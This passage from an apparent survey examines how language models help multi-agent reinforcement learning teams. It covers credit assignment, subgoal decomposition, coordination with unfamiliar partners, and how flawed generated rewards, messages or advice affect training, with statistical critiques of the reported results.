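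Some real errors vary from one answer to the next. Getting a second answer per pair from the compressed Llama 70B raised the Two-Switch team's return to the best possible value, and getting five answers from Mixtral helped single agents.

Training must still discourage delay, even when the language model is questioned repeatedly. Without discounting, a direct route and a long detour between the same two states produce the same total change in score. Lin found that single agents needed a penalty for each step or a discount on later rewards, although its exact size mattered less than when the score itself was the reward.

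### Comparing teammates with one another

In *MARS-RA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model that reads images choose which of two agents was contributing more at the same moment. They fitted Bradley–Terry scores to these choices, converted the scores into shares that add up to 1, and used each agent's share as its potential. Unlike Lin and colleagues, they included γ, set the potential to zero at the end and added the bonus to the team's reward.

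Because the shares always add up to 1, the team's bonuses add up to γ − 1 at every step before the end. With γ = 0.99 and a weight of 1 on the bonus, that total is −0.01, whether the team is doing well or badly. If two robots advance equally, neither share rises. Each can still gain by getting ahead of the other, which may be enough to make both advance.

Wang and colleagues tested this in simulated rooms where robots can run out of battery and return later. The team reward was 1 for success and −1 for a collision or running out of time. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, two robots passed through a gate in 52% of runs, three herded sheep in 68% and four collected balls in 46%. Without the bonus, the success rates were 2%, 6% and 3%. Asking the model to score each agent directly gave worse and less stable results in these rooms, but about equally good results in Overcooked.

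They also checked the comparisons against a detailed reward that uses information from inside the simulator. GPT-5.1's answers matched it 72% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 70%, and those of three small Qwen models 43% to 52%. Since ties were allowed, random guessing among the three possible answers would be right about a third of the time. Most mistakes occurred when both robots faced a wall. Extra questions helped, especially with the less accurate models.

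This method can need far more answers than LCA. The robots make a decision every 32 simulator steps, so a training run of 50 million steps contains about 1.6 million decisions. Four robots form 12 ordered pairs, so asking one question per pair at every decision would take nearly 19 million questions. LCA needed 4,400 comparisons for Two-Switch because its scoring network generalizes to states outside those comparisons.

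Wang and colleagues also trained two robots in a 3D scan of a real room, using a small Qwen model as the judge. The real robots then entered the room without colliding in 16 of 25 attempts, with no language model running.

### Assigning a subgoal to each agent

A language model can also divide the work before the agents act. In SAMA, a method from *Multi-Agent Credit Assignment with Pretrained Language Models* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), the model proposes the team's next goal, splits it into one subgoal per agent and assigns the subgoals. In a kitchen, one chef might have to fetch an onion while the other fetches a plate. Because each agent has its own task, its reward doesn't have to be a share of the team's result.

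The earlier version, *Semantically Aligned Task Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), describes the training procedure. The language model writes subgoals for many possible situations in advance, along with short programs that return 1 when an agent has completed a subgoal and 0 otherwise. These rewards train the agents to follow written subgoals. In Overcooked, SAMA performed nearly as well as the best existing methods, and sometimes better, with a tenth to a fifth as much training data.

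Unlike LCA, SAMA needs the language model during play to choose new subgoals. If an agent fails, the system resets the game, replays it to the earlier state and asks for a new plan, up to three times. The reported performance doesn't count these trials, and a real robot can't rewind after dropping a plate. In Wang and colleagues' tests, SAMA did about as well as their ranking method in Overcooked but worse on all three robot tasks. They attribute the worse robot results partly to continuous movement being hard to divide into clear subgoals.

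## Performance with partners not met in training

A robot that joins an unfamiliar team may misunderstand its teammates' messages, or it may understand them but not share the team's habits, such as which robot gives way at a door. Training on human language should help the robot understand messages, but habits come from practice with particular partners. A fair test of whether language helps a newcomer has to measure the two problems separately.

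### Trained agents with a GPT-4 teammate

Li and colleagues tested LangGround, which trains agents' messages to match GPT-4's text, in teams of two trained agents and one GPT-4 agent. An embedding model turned GPT-4's sentences into vectors for the trained agents, and the lookup turned their vectors into sentences for GPT-4. Each kind of team played 24 runs, eight for each of three random seeds. The table gives the average number of steps to finish, with standard deviations.

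| Team | Predator Prey, vision 1 | Predator Prey, vision 0 | Urban Search and Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGround only | 4.3 ± 1.20 | 10.9 ± 4.53 | 22.0 ± 4.24 |
| GPT-4 only | 6.8 ± 5.20 | 11.6 ± 5.30 | 15.9 ± 3.37 |
| LangGround with GPT-4 | 8.5 ± 5.76 | 15.5 ± 4.80 | 23.2 ± 10.61 |
| aeComm with GPT-4 | 10.3 ± 6.46 | 17.5 ± 4.60 | 20.3 ± 9.07 |
| No communication, with GPT-4 | 10.6 ± 5.73 | 20.0 ± 0.00 | 32.4 ± 13.47 |

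In every task, the mixed LangGround teams were slower than teams of only LangGround agents or only GPT-4 agents. Even in the rescue mission, where GPT-4 agents did much better on their own, adding one to a pair of LangGround agents did not help.

Li and colleagues instead emphasise that their mixed teams beat teams with silent agents in all three tasks, and teams with aeComm agents, whose private code has no link to language, in two. They attribute this to information shared through the aligned language.

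The standard deviations are large, so the averages are uncertain. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. For the mixed LangGround team at vision 1, that is 5.76 / √24 = 1.18 steps, and for the team with silent agents it is 1.17. The standard error of the difference between them is √(1.18² + 1.17²) = 1.66, so LangGround's lead of 2.1 steps is only 1.3 standard errors. Chance alone often produces differences of less than two. Here are all six leads, with a minus sign where LangGround was slower:

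| LangGround's lead over | Vision 1 | Vision 0 | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent agents | 2.1 steps (1.3 standard errors) | 4.5 (4.6) | 9.2 (2.6) |
| aeComm agents | 1.8 steps (1.0) | 2.0 (1.5) | −2.9 (−1.0) |

The two clear leads are both over silent agents. At vision 0, teams with silent agents used all 20 allowed steps in every run.

Silent agents are a poor comparison for judging language, though, because two LangGround agents learned their messages together and can inform each other even if GPT-4 understands nothing they send. Two aeComm agents should have the same advantage without any language training, so they are the better control. None of LangGround's differences from aeComm reaches two standard errors, and in the rescue mission the aeComm teams finished sooner on average. If the averages and spreads at vision 1 stayed the same, each team would need about 93 runs for the 1.8-step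 lead to reach two standard errors.

The calculation also treats all 24 runs as independent. If runs with the same seed resemble one another, the true uncertainty is larger.

The rescue result is a difference of one standard error, which needs no special explanation, though Li and colleagues attribute it to reward affecting messages more strongly in harder tasks.

Using GPT-4 as the partner also favoured LangGround, whose agents had already trained on GPT-4's way of reporting. Li and colleagues used it in place of a human because they had limited time and resources.

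### The same test with compressed symbols

Du and colleagues repeated the test with GLC, which links 32-bit messages to GPT-4's text. Teams of two GLC agents and one GPT-4 agent averaged 7.9 steps at vision 1, 14.2 at vision 0 and 18.7 in the rescue mission. These were the best averages of any mixed team, but they beat LangGround's by only 0.4, 1.0 and 1.7 standard errors.

GLC leads aeComm by 1.5, 2.8 and 0.7 standard errors. The largest lead, at vision 0 (14.2 steps against 17.7), is the strongest evidence in either paper that language training helps with a GPT-4 partner. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance even once in six comparisons. However, GLC differs from aeComm in more than language, and its agents are also faster when teamed with each other. GLC agents trained without the language loss would be a better control, but Du and colleagues tested them only with one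 another.

Their figures for the older methods add little independent evidence. The averages for all-GPT-4 teams and for mixed aeComm teams are within 0.2 steps of Li and colleagues' averages in every task, although two independent sets of 24 runs would typically differ by about a step. Reused seeds or reused results could explain the match. One entry is also impossible as reported, because mixed teams with silent agents averaged 20.21 steps at vision 0, where a run ends after 20.

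It is also unclear how GLC agents processed GPT-4's messages. They normally receive 32-bit symbols from one another, but in the mixed teams they received GPT-4's sentences as embeddings. Du and colleagues do not describe a step that converts an embedding into symbols.

### Teams mixed from separate training runs

A milder test combines agents from different teams trained by the same method. Toquebiau and colleagues did this with four predators on an 18 by 18 grid. They label each team with one letter per agent, and agents that trained together share a letter. The teams range from AAAA, where all four trained together, through AAAB, AABB and AABC to ABCD, where each agent comes from a different training run. They ran 25,000 episodes with each composition, so luck within the episodes changes a success rate by only about 0.3 percentage points. The choice of trained teams from which the agents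 were drawn probably matters more.

Success fell clearly as teams became more mixed, both for agents that learned messages from reward alone and for those trained with an autoencoder. LangGround-style agents lost about as much as the reward-only agents. The language-augmented agents, which learn to read and write words, declined only moderately and had the highest success rate in every team composition.

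Suppose a team succeeds in 90% of runs when its members work together and 50% when they work with new partners. If perfect translation between the two groups' message codes raised the 50% to 80%, misunderstood messages would account for 30 of the 40 lost percentage points and mismatched habits for the other 10.

Agents that never communicate provide a rough version of this test, since their losses can't come from messages. Mixing them lowered their success only slightly, which suggests that differences in habits matter little in this task. But communicating agents may form more specialised habits, because they can plan around what teammates report. Toquebiau and colleagues consider the two causes hard to separate. They also trained agents that send perfect descriptions from a hand-written function. Those messages mean the same in every run, so mixing these agents would measure the effect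 of habits more directly.

The result for the LangGround-style agents casts doubt on the idea that matching sentence embeddings gives separate teams a common language. Two teams trained toward the same embeddings can still give private meanings to any feature of a message that the loss doesn't constrain. LangGround's loss uses cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length, so one team could send (3, 4) for "prey north" and (6, 8) for "prey north, and I am staying here". Both vectors would match the embedding of "prey north" perfectly, and an agent from another team would miss the difference. Toquebiau and colleagues' version might leave fewer features unconstrained, but its messages only approximate their targets, so teammates can still learn to rely on small deviations.

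Agents that communicate in words have less scope to develop such codes. An outsider that receives "Prey North" gets the same symbols as a familiar teammate would. But all the language-augmented agents learned those words from the same rules, so this test doesn't show how they would cope with a partner that uses different ones.

### Programs that cooperate across separate runs

Chirra and colleagues applied the same kind of test, which they call inter-seed cross-play, to behaviour that language models write as code. They regard a good result as necessary but not sufficient for working with unfamiliar partners. A method whose separate runs can't cooperate with each other is unlikely to do well with anyone else.

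Each run began in an empty workspace with a description of the game and an instruction to write a policy that would work with independently written partners. The language model could test its policy only in games between copies of it, and could revise it after those games. During play, each copy used only its own observations and memory.

The table shows average scores in two kitchens of Overcooked V2, a later version of the cooking game. In the second kitchen, partners have to settle on a convention while they play. Each cell gives the score for two players from the same run, followed by the score for two players from different runs.

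| Method | Grounded coordination, simple | Test-time convention, wide |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play network | 154 → −55 | 194 → −30 |
| Other-Play network | 122 → 4 | 175 → −11 |
| GPT-6 Astra's programs | 138 → 137 | 214 → 177 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's programs | 134 → 134 | 231 → 218 |

Other-Play is an established method that uses symmetries in a game to discourage arbitrary conventions. Networks trained with it scored slightly higher with unfamiliar partners than ordinary networks did, but still scored almost nothing. The programs written by language models lost far less, although results varied by model. In the second kitchen, the score of Claude Opus 5's programs fell from 209 to 120.

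In a version of the cooperative card game Yokai with nine cards and imperfect memory, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 6.9 points when paired with programs from other runs. Human pairs averaged 5.7 points over 25 games of the same version, but Chirra and colleagues treat this small sample only as an illustration.

Copying known solutions doesn't seem to explain these results. GPT-6 Astra couldn't correctly name any of the six standard Overcooked V2 kitchens, and the programs also worked together in newly designed kitchens. Programs written by models from different families also cooperated. Some programs take whichever role the partner leaves open or settle on a convention during the game.

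These results suggest that language models can help even without readable messages. The programs adjust to partners whose habits differ from their own, whereas LangGround and GLC mainly address misunderstood messages.

### Practising with a greater variety of partners

An agent that trains only with copies of itself never encounters a partner that behaves differently. Researchers often add variety by changing random settings or by rewarding policies for being incompatible with existing ones. The resulting partners may differ in ways that have no clear meaning.

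*LLM-Assisted Semantically Diverse Teammate Generation for Efficient Multi-agent Coordination* (ICML 2025) presents SemDiv, which instead bases teammates on verbal descriptions. In each round, a language model describes a new way of cooperating, and the system turns that description into a reward for training a teammate. The learning agent then practises with a growing collection of these teammates.

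In a kitchen, for example, one description might be "always fetch the plates" and another "stay near the stove and wait for ingredients". Random changes might never produce a cook who waits, because waiting earns no reward until the partner also learns to bring ingredients.

SemDiv was tested in four environments, each with five representative teammates that the agent had not met. The paper reports that SemDiv coordinated better than earlier methods and generated teammates with behaviours that those methods could not produce. How well these results carry over to real use depends on the choice of test partners, and Chirra and colleagues caution that a varied set of unseen partners doesn't necessarily resemble the ones an agent will meet in practice.

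*Algorithmic Prompt Generation for Diverse Human-like Teaming and Communication* (2025) addresses this concern by modeling agents on human teams. The researchers observed people playing Steakhouse, a game inspired by Overcooked, and found that teams differed in how evenly they shared the work, among other things. They then used an automatic search to find prompts that made language-model agents vary in the same ways. The agents also reproduced the effects of communication seen in the human teams. Such agents could serve as more realistic practice partners, although each needs a language model to run.

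### Working out what kind of partner it is

An agent can also prepare several policies in advance and choose among them once it recognises its partner. *RECOLLAB* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) used GPT-5 to make that choice in Overcooked.

They trained five kinds of chef by changing what each earned reward for. One focused on putting onions in pots, one on picking up plates and one on serving soup. A fourth received a mixture of these rewards, and the fifth had no extra reward. For each chef, they also trained a partner policy to work well with it. A new game then proceeds in five steps:

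1. For the first 20 of 400 time steps, the agent uses the policy that suits the fifth chef.
2. A program summarises what the other chef did, such as how long it stood near the plates.
3. GPT-5 receives this summary with a guide that gives the average and spread of each measurement for every kind of chef.
4. GPT-5 names the most likely kind.
5. The agent switches to the matching policy for the rest of the game.

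To choose the measurements, Wallace and colleagues calculated the mutual information between each feature f and the chef's type τ:

I(f; τ) = Σ p(f, τ) log [ p(f, τ) / (p(f) p(τ)) ]

This score is zero when a feature carries no information about the type. With five equally likely types, a feature that always identified the right one would score log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Time spent near the plates or the serving window was informative, but handovers between chefs were not.

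The basic version is called CoLLAB. ReCoLLAB adds five examples from earlier games to the prompt, chosen because their summaries have embeddings similar to the new one. Two baselines use no language model. Logistic regression is a simple statistical classifier trained on the same features. PLASTIC keeps a probability for every type and updates it after each action:

P(type | action) ∝ P(type) × P(action | type)

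Suppose a chef is equally likely to focus on plates or pots. In a given situation, a plate-focused chef walks to the plates with probability 0.6, and a pot-focused chef does so with probability 0.2. If the chef walks to the plates the first two times this situation arises, the odds that the chef focuses on plates are 0.6² to 0.2², or 9 to 1.

Each cell below gives the percentage of chefs identified correctly, followed by the average score.

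| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the correct type | 188 | 272 | 188 |
| Logistic regression | 96%, 130 | 69%, 201 | 81%, 140 |
| PLASTIC | 81%, 119 | 69%, 201 | 58%, 134 |
| CoLLAB | 66%, 103 | 39%, 150 | 35%, 66 |
| ReCoLLAB | 92%, 121 | 77%, 182 | 96%, 146 |
| Never switches policy | 46 | 190 | 44 |

GPT-5 did poorly with only the written guide. Adding examples made it the most accurate method overall and raised its average score over the three kitchens from 106 to 150. PLASTIC and logistic regression, which don't use a language model, averaged 151 and 157, about equal to ReCoLLAB given the five seeds and standard deviations of 11 to 41 points. In Asymmetric Advantages, an agent that never switched scored slightly more than ReCoLLAB.

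Recognising a chef only helps if different chefs need different partners, and some of these five may not. The timing of the guess also matters. In Coordination Ring, GPT-5's guesses were almost random after 5 steps and most accurate after 20. Waiting longer lowered the score. Wallace and colleagues suggest this is because the two chefs settle into a poor routine that is hard to leave.

All five kinds of chef were in the guide and the example collection, so the agent never met a new kind of partner. A chef of another kind, such as one who washed dishes first, would still have received one of the five labels. A language model might be better than a fixed classifier at detecting that none of the labels fits, but this experiment didn't give it that option. The method calls GPT-5 only once per game, which keeps delay and cost low.

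Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *Efficient Teammate Adaptation with Language-assisted Progressive Intention Alignment*. Their method, TALP, takes initial expectations about a teammate's intentions from language, then updates them by Bayes' rule within a single episode.

### When the partners are language models themselves

A language model can also be the newcomer. *Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration* (2024) added one to a team of different kinds of robots that followed fixed rules. The team's success rate was 15.3% without a newcomer, 15.5% with PLASTIC, 17.4% with a rule-based newcomer and 20.3% with the best language-model version.

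The maze experiments by Davidson and colleagues show more closely what happens when language models have to reach an understanding with one another. The two partners, each with half of a 6 by 6 map, had to agree on every move, but nobody told them how to describe positions. If the shortest route has a steps and the pair stops b steps from the goal, its score is

(a − b) / a

On an 8-step route, a pair that stops 2 steps from the goal scores 0.75, and one that ends 10 steps from it scores −0.25.

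The opening message made a large difference. Together, OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 began and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini began. In the examples Davidson and colleagues analysed, o3 began by defining the coordinate system and the starting position, and asked for the missing cells. When GPT-4.1 mini began without doing so, o3 partly copied its looser style and planned only a step or two ahead.

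Next, o3 wrote only the first message before a weaker model replaced it. This improved the results substantially, although o3 had seen only its own half of the map and so couldn't have revealed the route. The longer the weaker models had been talking before o3 joined, the less it helped.

Models from different families sometimes had more difficulty working together. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini each did better when paired with a copy of itself than with the other. Pairs of identical models also had about 40% lower odds of any disagreement than pairs of different models.

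An agent trained with LangGround probably couldn't open a game as o3 did. Its messages can only be translated into sentences that GPT-4 wrote while playing with copies of itself. Those copies all received positions in the same format, so they had little need to clarify which number was the row. A designer could easily remove this source of confusion by adding a fixed opening message that defines the coordinates.

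Language models can also account for a new partner by planning before every move, if the task allows enough time. In *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that uses small language models to simulate possible continuations of an Overcooked game before it acts. The agent outperformed the alternatives with unseen partners and improved with more computing time, though on a robot that extra time would delay each action.

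### Trials with people

Li et al., Du et al. and Toquebiau et al. all cite teamwork with humans as one reason for their methods, but none tested a team with a human member. In the closest trial, Hu and Sadigh's agents played Hanabi with ten people, but the agents sent game hints rather than sentences, so the trial provides little evidence about translated messages.

Simulated people are more common. For *From Strangers to Assistants*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a household simulator in which a language model plays a resident and a robot has to work out what the resident wants from remarks such as "I want something sweet and crunchy". The Overcooked tests in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) include a network trained to imitate human players. Simulated people make large experiments practical, but they don't become confused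 or stop reading messages as a busy person might.

*Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (2026) measured how simulated rescue agents respond when someone changes the mission in ordinary language. Agents trained with language adapted their strategy in 70% to 72% of cases, usually within one or two decisions, compared with about 50% for agents trained without it. This is evidence that language training helps agents follow new instructions, but not that people can understand and use the agents' own reports.

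Other recent studies provide methods for testing agents with people. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), people played Overcooked in a web browser with agents trained without language. The participants didn't know which method had produced each partner, and the order of partners varied. The study measured collisions, and participants rated the teamwork from 1 to 7.

Trials that focus on conversation need other measures. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) has a person and an AI model solve puzzles through text, with or without snapshots of the work area. It counts the words they use in each round, because partners who understand each other should need fewer as they go on. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026), Zeng, Li and colleagues paid online participants to play a game of describing and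 identifying objects. As the title states, vision-language models and people establish shared meanings differently, which is a reason to doubt that success with GPT-4 predicts success with people.

A trial of LangGround could combine these designs. People would replace GPT-4 in the rescue mission, and each would play some games with the agents' real translations and others with sentences drawn at random from the same dataset. The sentences would be equally fluent in both cases, and the agents would follow the same policy. If people finished sooner with the real translations, the difference would come from the information in those messages.

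## How results depend on the quality of the generated material

Every method described so far trains a team on material that a language model wrote, and that material can be faulty in several ways. A program may crash or fail to follow its instructions. A set of example messages may leave out situations that the team will meet. A message or a piece of advice may be false, and a correctly coded reward may still encourage behavior other than what people want. Researchers have measured some of these faults much more carefully than others.

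### How often the output is usable

For LLM-aided MARL, Zhu and colleagues tested how often OpenAI's o1-preview wrote a successful prior policy and reward function for shape assembly. Across 200 trials, they compared the full prompt with versions that lacked the guiding questions, the ready-made functions or both.

| | With guiding questions | Without guiding questions |
|---|---|---|
| With ready-made functions | 68.5% | 40.0% |
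| Without ready-made functions | 2.5% | 1.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the functions. The questions added 28.5 percentage points when the model also had the functions, and almost nothing when it didn't. If each prompt had 200 trials, the two figures in the bottom row represent five and two successes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

An output counted as a success only if its logic agreed with the policy and reward that Zhu and colleagues had used to train their robots. A program with a different but sensible approach, such as an extra force toward free cells, would presumably have counted as a failure. Agreement doesn't guarantee a good team either, since Zhu and colleagues found their own reward too simple for "L" and "T". They didn't train teams on the failed outputs, so the test didn't measure how much a bad program would have worsened a team's performance.

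The design process that Zhu and colleagues call fully automated still depends on a person. The language model writes two functions after that person has prepared the task for it. The person also sets the robots' parameters, adapts the prompt for each new task and makes any changes that the model's review calls for.

Nearly one output in three fails, so someone also has to tell good outputs from bad ones. If attempts fail independently, three attempts include at least one success 97% of the time (1 − 0.315³), but this helps only if the reviewer can identify it. Zhu and colleagues don't report how often reviewers can do so.

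Newer models may need less preparation. In *Auto-HSI* (2026), DeepSeek v4 Pro, DeepSeek v4 Flash and Gemma 4 31B wrote control programs for robot swarms from descriptions in ordinary language, with prompts that varied in detail. In 91.4% of 270 trials, the simulated robots moved much as they did under a reference program. This rate isn't comparable with 68.5% because the task and the test of success differ. Judging movement is fairer than judging logic because it accepts any program that produces the right behaviour. Repeating Zhu and colleagues' four prompts with a current model would show whether the ready-made functions are still essential.

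Crashes are the easiest fault to handle, because the error message can go straight back to the model, as in LMAC. A program that runs but makes no progress is harder to detect. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write advice programs for a single agent in small simulated rooms. Some programs made the agent walk in circles or alternate between the same few actions. Kadkol and Wong watched each program run and described its faults to the model in plain language. The simplest task needed no corrections and the longest needed about six.

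### Situations without examples

LangGround's agents have no text to imitate in situations that GPT-4's text doesn't cover. To see how much this matters, Li and colleagues trained teams on the 10 by 10 Predator Prey board with GPT-4's text for only some situations, then compared the agents' messages with the withheld text.

| Share of situations with text in training | BLEU | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
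| 100% | 0.633 | 0.775 |
| 75% | 0.498 | 0.667 |
| 50% | 0.308 | 0.304 |
| 25% | 0.224 | 0.188 |

Li and colleagues say they measured both scores in situations without text, but the team in the top row has all the text, so it has no such situations. That row presumably shows the score in ordinary situations, which makes it a ceiling for the others. The evidence about unfamiliar situations is therefore the fall in cosine similarity from 0.667 to 0.188.

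Part of this fall may come from agents having no text for neighbouring situations to generalise from. If Li and colleagues removed text at random, a cell with four neighbours would lose the text for all four 0.4% of the time at 75% coverage, 6% at 50% and 32% at 25%. This doesn't explain why the steepest drop comes between 75% and 50%, and without repeated runs it is hard to tell how reliable the exact shape of the fall is.

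In a second test with smaller gaps in the data, Li and colleagues trained agents on the 5 by 5 board at vision 0 in runs where the prey never appeared in four of the cells. The agents still completed the task when the prey was in those cells, and their messages were about as similar to GPT-4's text as usual, with similarities of 0.78 to 0.82. None of the four cells touched another, so the agents had met prey in every cell around each one. They seem able to generalize to a few missing cells, but not from a quarter of the data to the rest of the board.

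Teams with more text also performed better at the task. Li and colleagues present this as a benefit of language grounding, but removing text also reduces the language loss's total influence on training, because the loss applies much less often when only a quarter of situations have text. Raising the loss's weight λ as coverage falls would separate this effect from the effect of gaps in the data.

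A program has fewer gaps of this kind because it computes a message for any observation. Bae and colleagues designed LMAC's message program on the original three-Baneling map and then tested it on changed versions. Switching the starting positions lowered the win rate from 75.2% to 73.4%, and reducing what the units could see lowered it to 74.2%. Both drops are smaller than the spread between seeds.

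### The choice of model and prompt

Bae and colleagues also repeated LMAC's design process with five language models. These are the average win rates on the four StarCraft maps:

| Model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.9 ± 1.9% |
| Claude Opus | 81.9 ± 2.6% |
| o1-mini | 81.8 ± 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.8 ± 1.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 79.8 ± 1.5% |

The best and worst of the five models' averages differ by 3.1 points. Differences between seeds alone would typically produce a gap of about 2.3 points if all five models had written equally good programs, so there is little sign that the choice among them mattered. However, none of the five is weak, and Bae and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the messages can depend on how well the model reasons.

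A shorter prompt also made little difference on the two maps where it was tested. It described the observations in blocks, stating, for example, that numbers 4 to 11 describe the enemy's visibility, distance, position, health, shield and type. It also kept the goal of letting agents reconstruct the state. The prompt therefore still included where to find the important facts and what to do with them. A prompt with a wrong label or no stated goal would be a harder test.

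The threshold α, which sets how close an agent's estimate must be to count as correct in the feedback to the model, affected the results more than the choice of model did. Win rates ranged from 77.2% with the strictest threshold to 82.9% with the best one. The most surprising result is the 80.2% at the loosest threshold, 0.5. According to the prompt, state values lie between 0 and 1, so a constant guess of 0.5 has a squared error of at most 0.25 and always passes. The feedback must then have shown that agents could recover nearly everything, yet the team did much better than with the first draft alone. Some of the benefit of revision may come just from asking the model for more information to share. Giving it randomly shuffled recovery rates would test this.

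Other designs depend more on the model. *MIRA* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) uses language models to suggest subgoals and short action sequences to a single agent. It stores the suggestions in a memory, rewards the agent for behaving similarly, and gradually replaces the suggestions with the agent's own best runs. Results differed clearly across six models. Gemma 3 27B's suggestions included checking the door after every pickup, which wasted steps, and the agent performed poorly. Claude Sonnet 4's suggestions favoured cautious exploration, and its agent improved early, stalled and later recovered. The agent using o4-mini achieved the highest final return, and the model's suggestions included detours that turned out to be useful.

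The difference from LMAC makes sense. LMAC's language model selects which facts agents receive, and the agents learn how to use them during training, so an unnecessary fact does little harm. In *MIRA*, the language model suggests actions, and the agent wastes time whenever it copies an unnecessary one.

### False messages

Li and colleagues argue that GPT-4's hallucinations, or false statements, do not directly affect the trained team's performance, because training uses only GPT-4's messages. In the same discussion, they say that the language loss guides the agents' actions. These claims are compatible only if "directly" is read so narrowly that hallucinations can still affect performance through the language loss.

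The learners never carry out GPT-4's plans, so they do not copy mistakes such as trying to walk through a wall. But a false message gives the language loss a false target, and reducing that loss changes the hidden state that the agent also uses to choose its action. If accurate text can improve behaviour this way, inaccurate text can presumably damage it. In Li and colleagues' experiments, agents failed to learn the task when the language loss was weighted too heavily, which shows that this loss can do harm.

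The damage from a false message should depend on the kind of error. Suppose GPT-4 always swapped row and column, reporting (0, 3) as (3, 0). Each cell would still have its own sentence, so the agents' vectors would stay distinct and the team might learn just as fast. However, a person reading the translations would go to the wrong cell.

Occasional errors should matter less, because training averages over them. Suppose that, for a given situation, GPT-4 names the right cell in 80% of its messages and one particular wrong cell in the rest. If the embeddings of the two sentences were at right angles, the best compromise between them would have a similarity of 0.97 to the correct sentence and 0.24 to the wrong one, so the lookup would still return the correct one. Real embeddings of sentences that differ only in a coordinate are much closer together, which leaves a smaller margin for error.

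A vague message could be worse for the team than a false one. If GPT-4 wrote "continuing to explore" in fifty different situations, the message would be true every time, but the loss would pull fifty vectors toward the same point and blur distinctions that teammates need.

Li and colleagues did not train agents on deliberately corrupted messages, so these predictions are untested. Colas and colleagues' simulated inventors lost almost all the benefit of their messages when the contents were random, but that test changed the messages during use, not during training.

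### Deliberately bad advice

Kadkol and Wong come closest to a controlled test of quality, although with only one agent. In their main task, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door, put the key down and pick up a box in the next room, and it receives a reward only at the end. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote a policy that solves this task with eight skills. Kadkol and Wong then made 15 damaged versions by replacing one or two of five skills with random actions, and trained agents on them with five seeds.

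They compared two ways of using the advice. One trains the agent's estimates of action values on successful runs of the advice, so the agent starts out by copying its actions. The other estimates only how promising each situation is, and gives every action there the same starting value:

Q(o, a) = V(o) for every action a

An agent trained this way rates standing near the key as promising, but has no initial preference for the action the advice recommends next. In both versions, the agent also follows the advice in 25% of its steps at first, and this share falls to 2.5% after a fifth of the training.

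The damage depended heavily on which skill was replaced with random actions. Random actions next to a key soon pick it up, so following the advice alone still scored about 0.88 when either picking up the key or opening the door was random. Agents that started from situation values reached about 0.9 within half a million steps. When movement toward the door was random, the advice alone scored 0.56, but the agent recovered almost as quickly. When movement toward the box was random, the advice alone scored 0.2, and the agent caught up only near the end of training. The worst pair of faults, random movement toward both the door and the box, left the agent at about 0.6, which was still much better than an agent without advice, whose score stayed near zero throughout.

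Agents that copied actions performed well at first, but their performance fell almost to zero between half a million and one million steps. With one skill damaged, it had recovered only to between 0.4 and 0.7 by two million steps. Kadkol and Wong attribute the collapse to new learning that overwrote the copied behaviour before the agent could make up for the missing skill. The two versions also differ in other ways, including whether they learn from failed runs, but the contrast suggests that flawed advice is safer for identifying good situations than for identifying good actions.

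Random actions are a mild error because they sometimes succeed by accident. In a separate experiment, Kadkol and Wong wrote bad, good and best advice by hand and used the version that copies actions. The bad advice looked only at the cell directly ahead, so the agent might try the door before it had the key. On two short tasks, agents ended up about equal whichever advice they had. On the key-and-box task, agents with the bad advice levelled off near 0.1, while the others started at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving.

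Nourzad and Joe-Wong tested bad advice that arrives late. Their agent learns from a combination of the usual advantage A and a term U that measures agreement with the stored suggestions:

Ã = ηA + ξU

During training, the weight η on A rises to 1, and the weight ξ on U, the term that comes from the suggestions, falls to 0. Early on, with A = 0.02, U = 0.5, η = 0.5 and ξ = 0.4, the suggestions contribute 0.20 of the total of 0.21. Later, with A = 0.3, the same U, η = 1 and ξ = 0.01, they contribute 0.005 of 0.305. In the final phase, Nourzad and Joe-Wong replaced o4-mini with Gemini Pro, which had given a misguided answer in a sample situation, and stopped screening the suggestions. The agent learned more slowly and its final return fell slightly. This was not a demanding test, because the suggestions had little influence by then.

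A team may find it harder than a single agent to recover from bad early advice. If poor advice taught both robots in the table-lifting example to collect boxes, neither would gain by changing its behavior alone after the advice stopped. The most direct evidence from teams is Lin and colleagues' experiment with reversed rankings, in which repeating the questions made up for random mistakes. The experiment did not test mistakes that the language model makes every time.

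### Correct code for the wrong goal

Zhu and colleagues wanted robots to fill a shape evenly. None of the three conditions in their reference reward explicitly requires even spacing, although exploring free cells tends to produce it. The language model reviews the code against its own list of goals, so the review can't reveal a goal missing from that list.

Training results can show that something is missing without always showing what it is. Urgun and Gungor point out that earlier reward-writing systems leave the language model to infer which incentive caused a failure. In their kitchen with the dividing counter, giving the model measurements of the incentives more than doubled the score.

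Su and colleagues warn that language models can write rewards that sound plausible but are wrong or unsafe, which could have severe consequences for physical robots. They suggest having a second model or a formal verifier check the reward code, limiting rewards to safe templates, and requiring a person's approval where safety is at stake.

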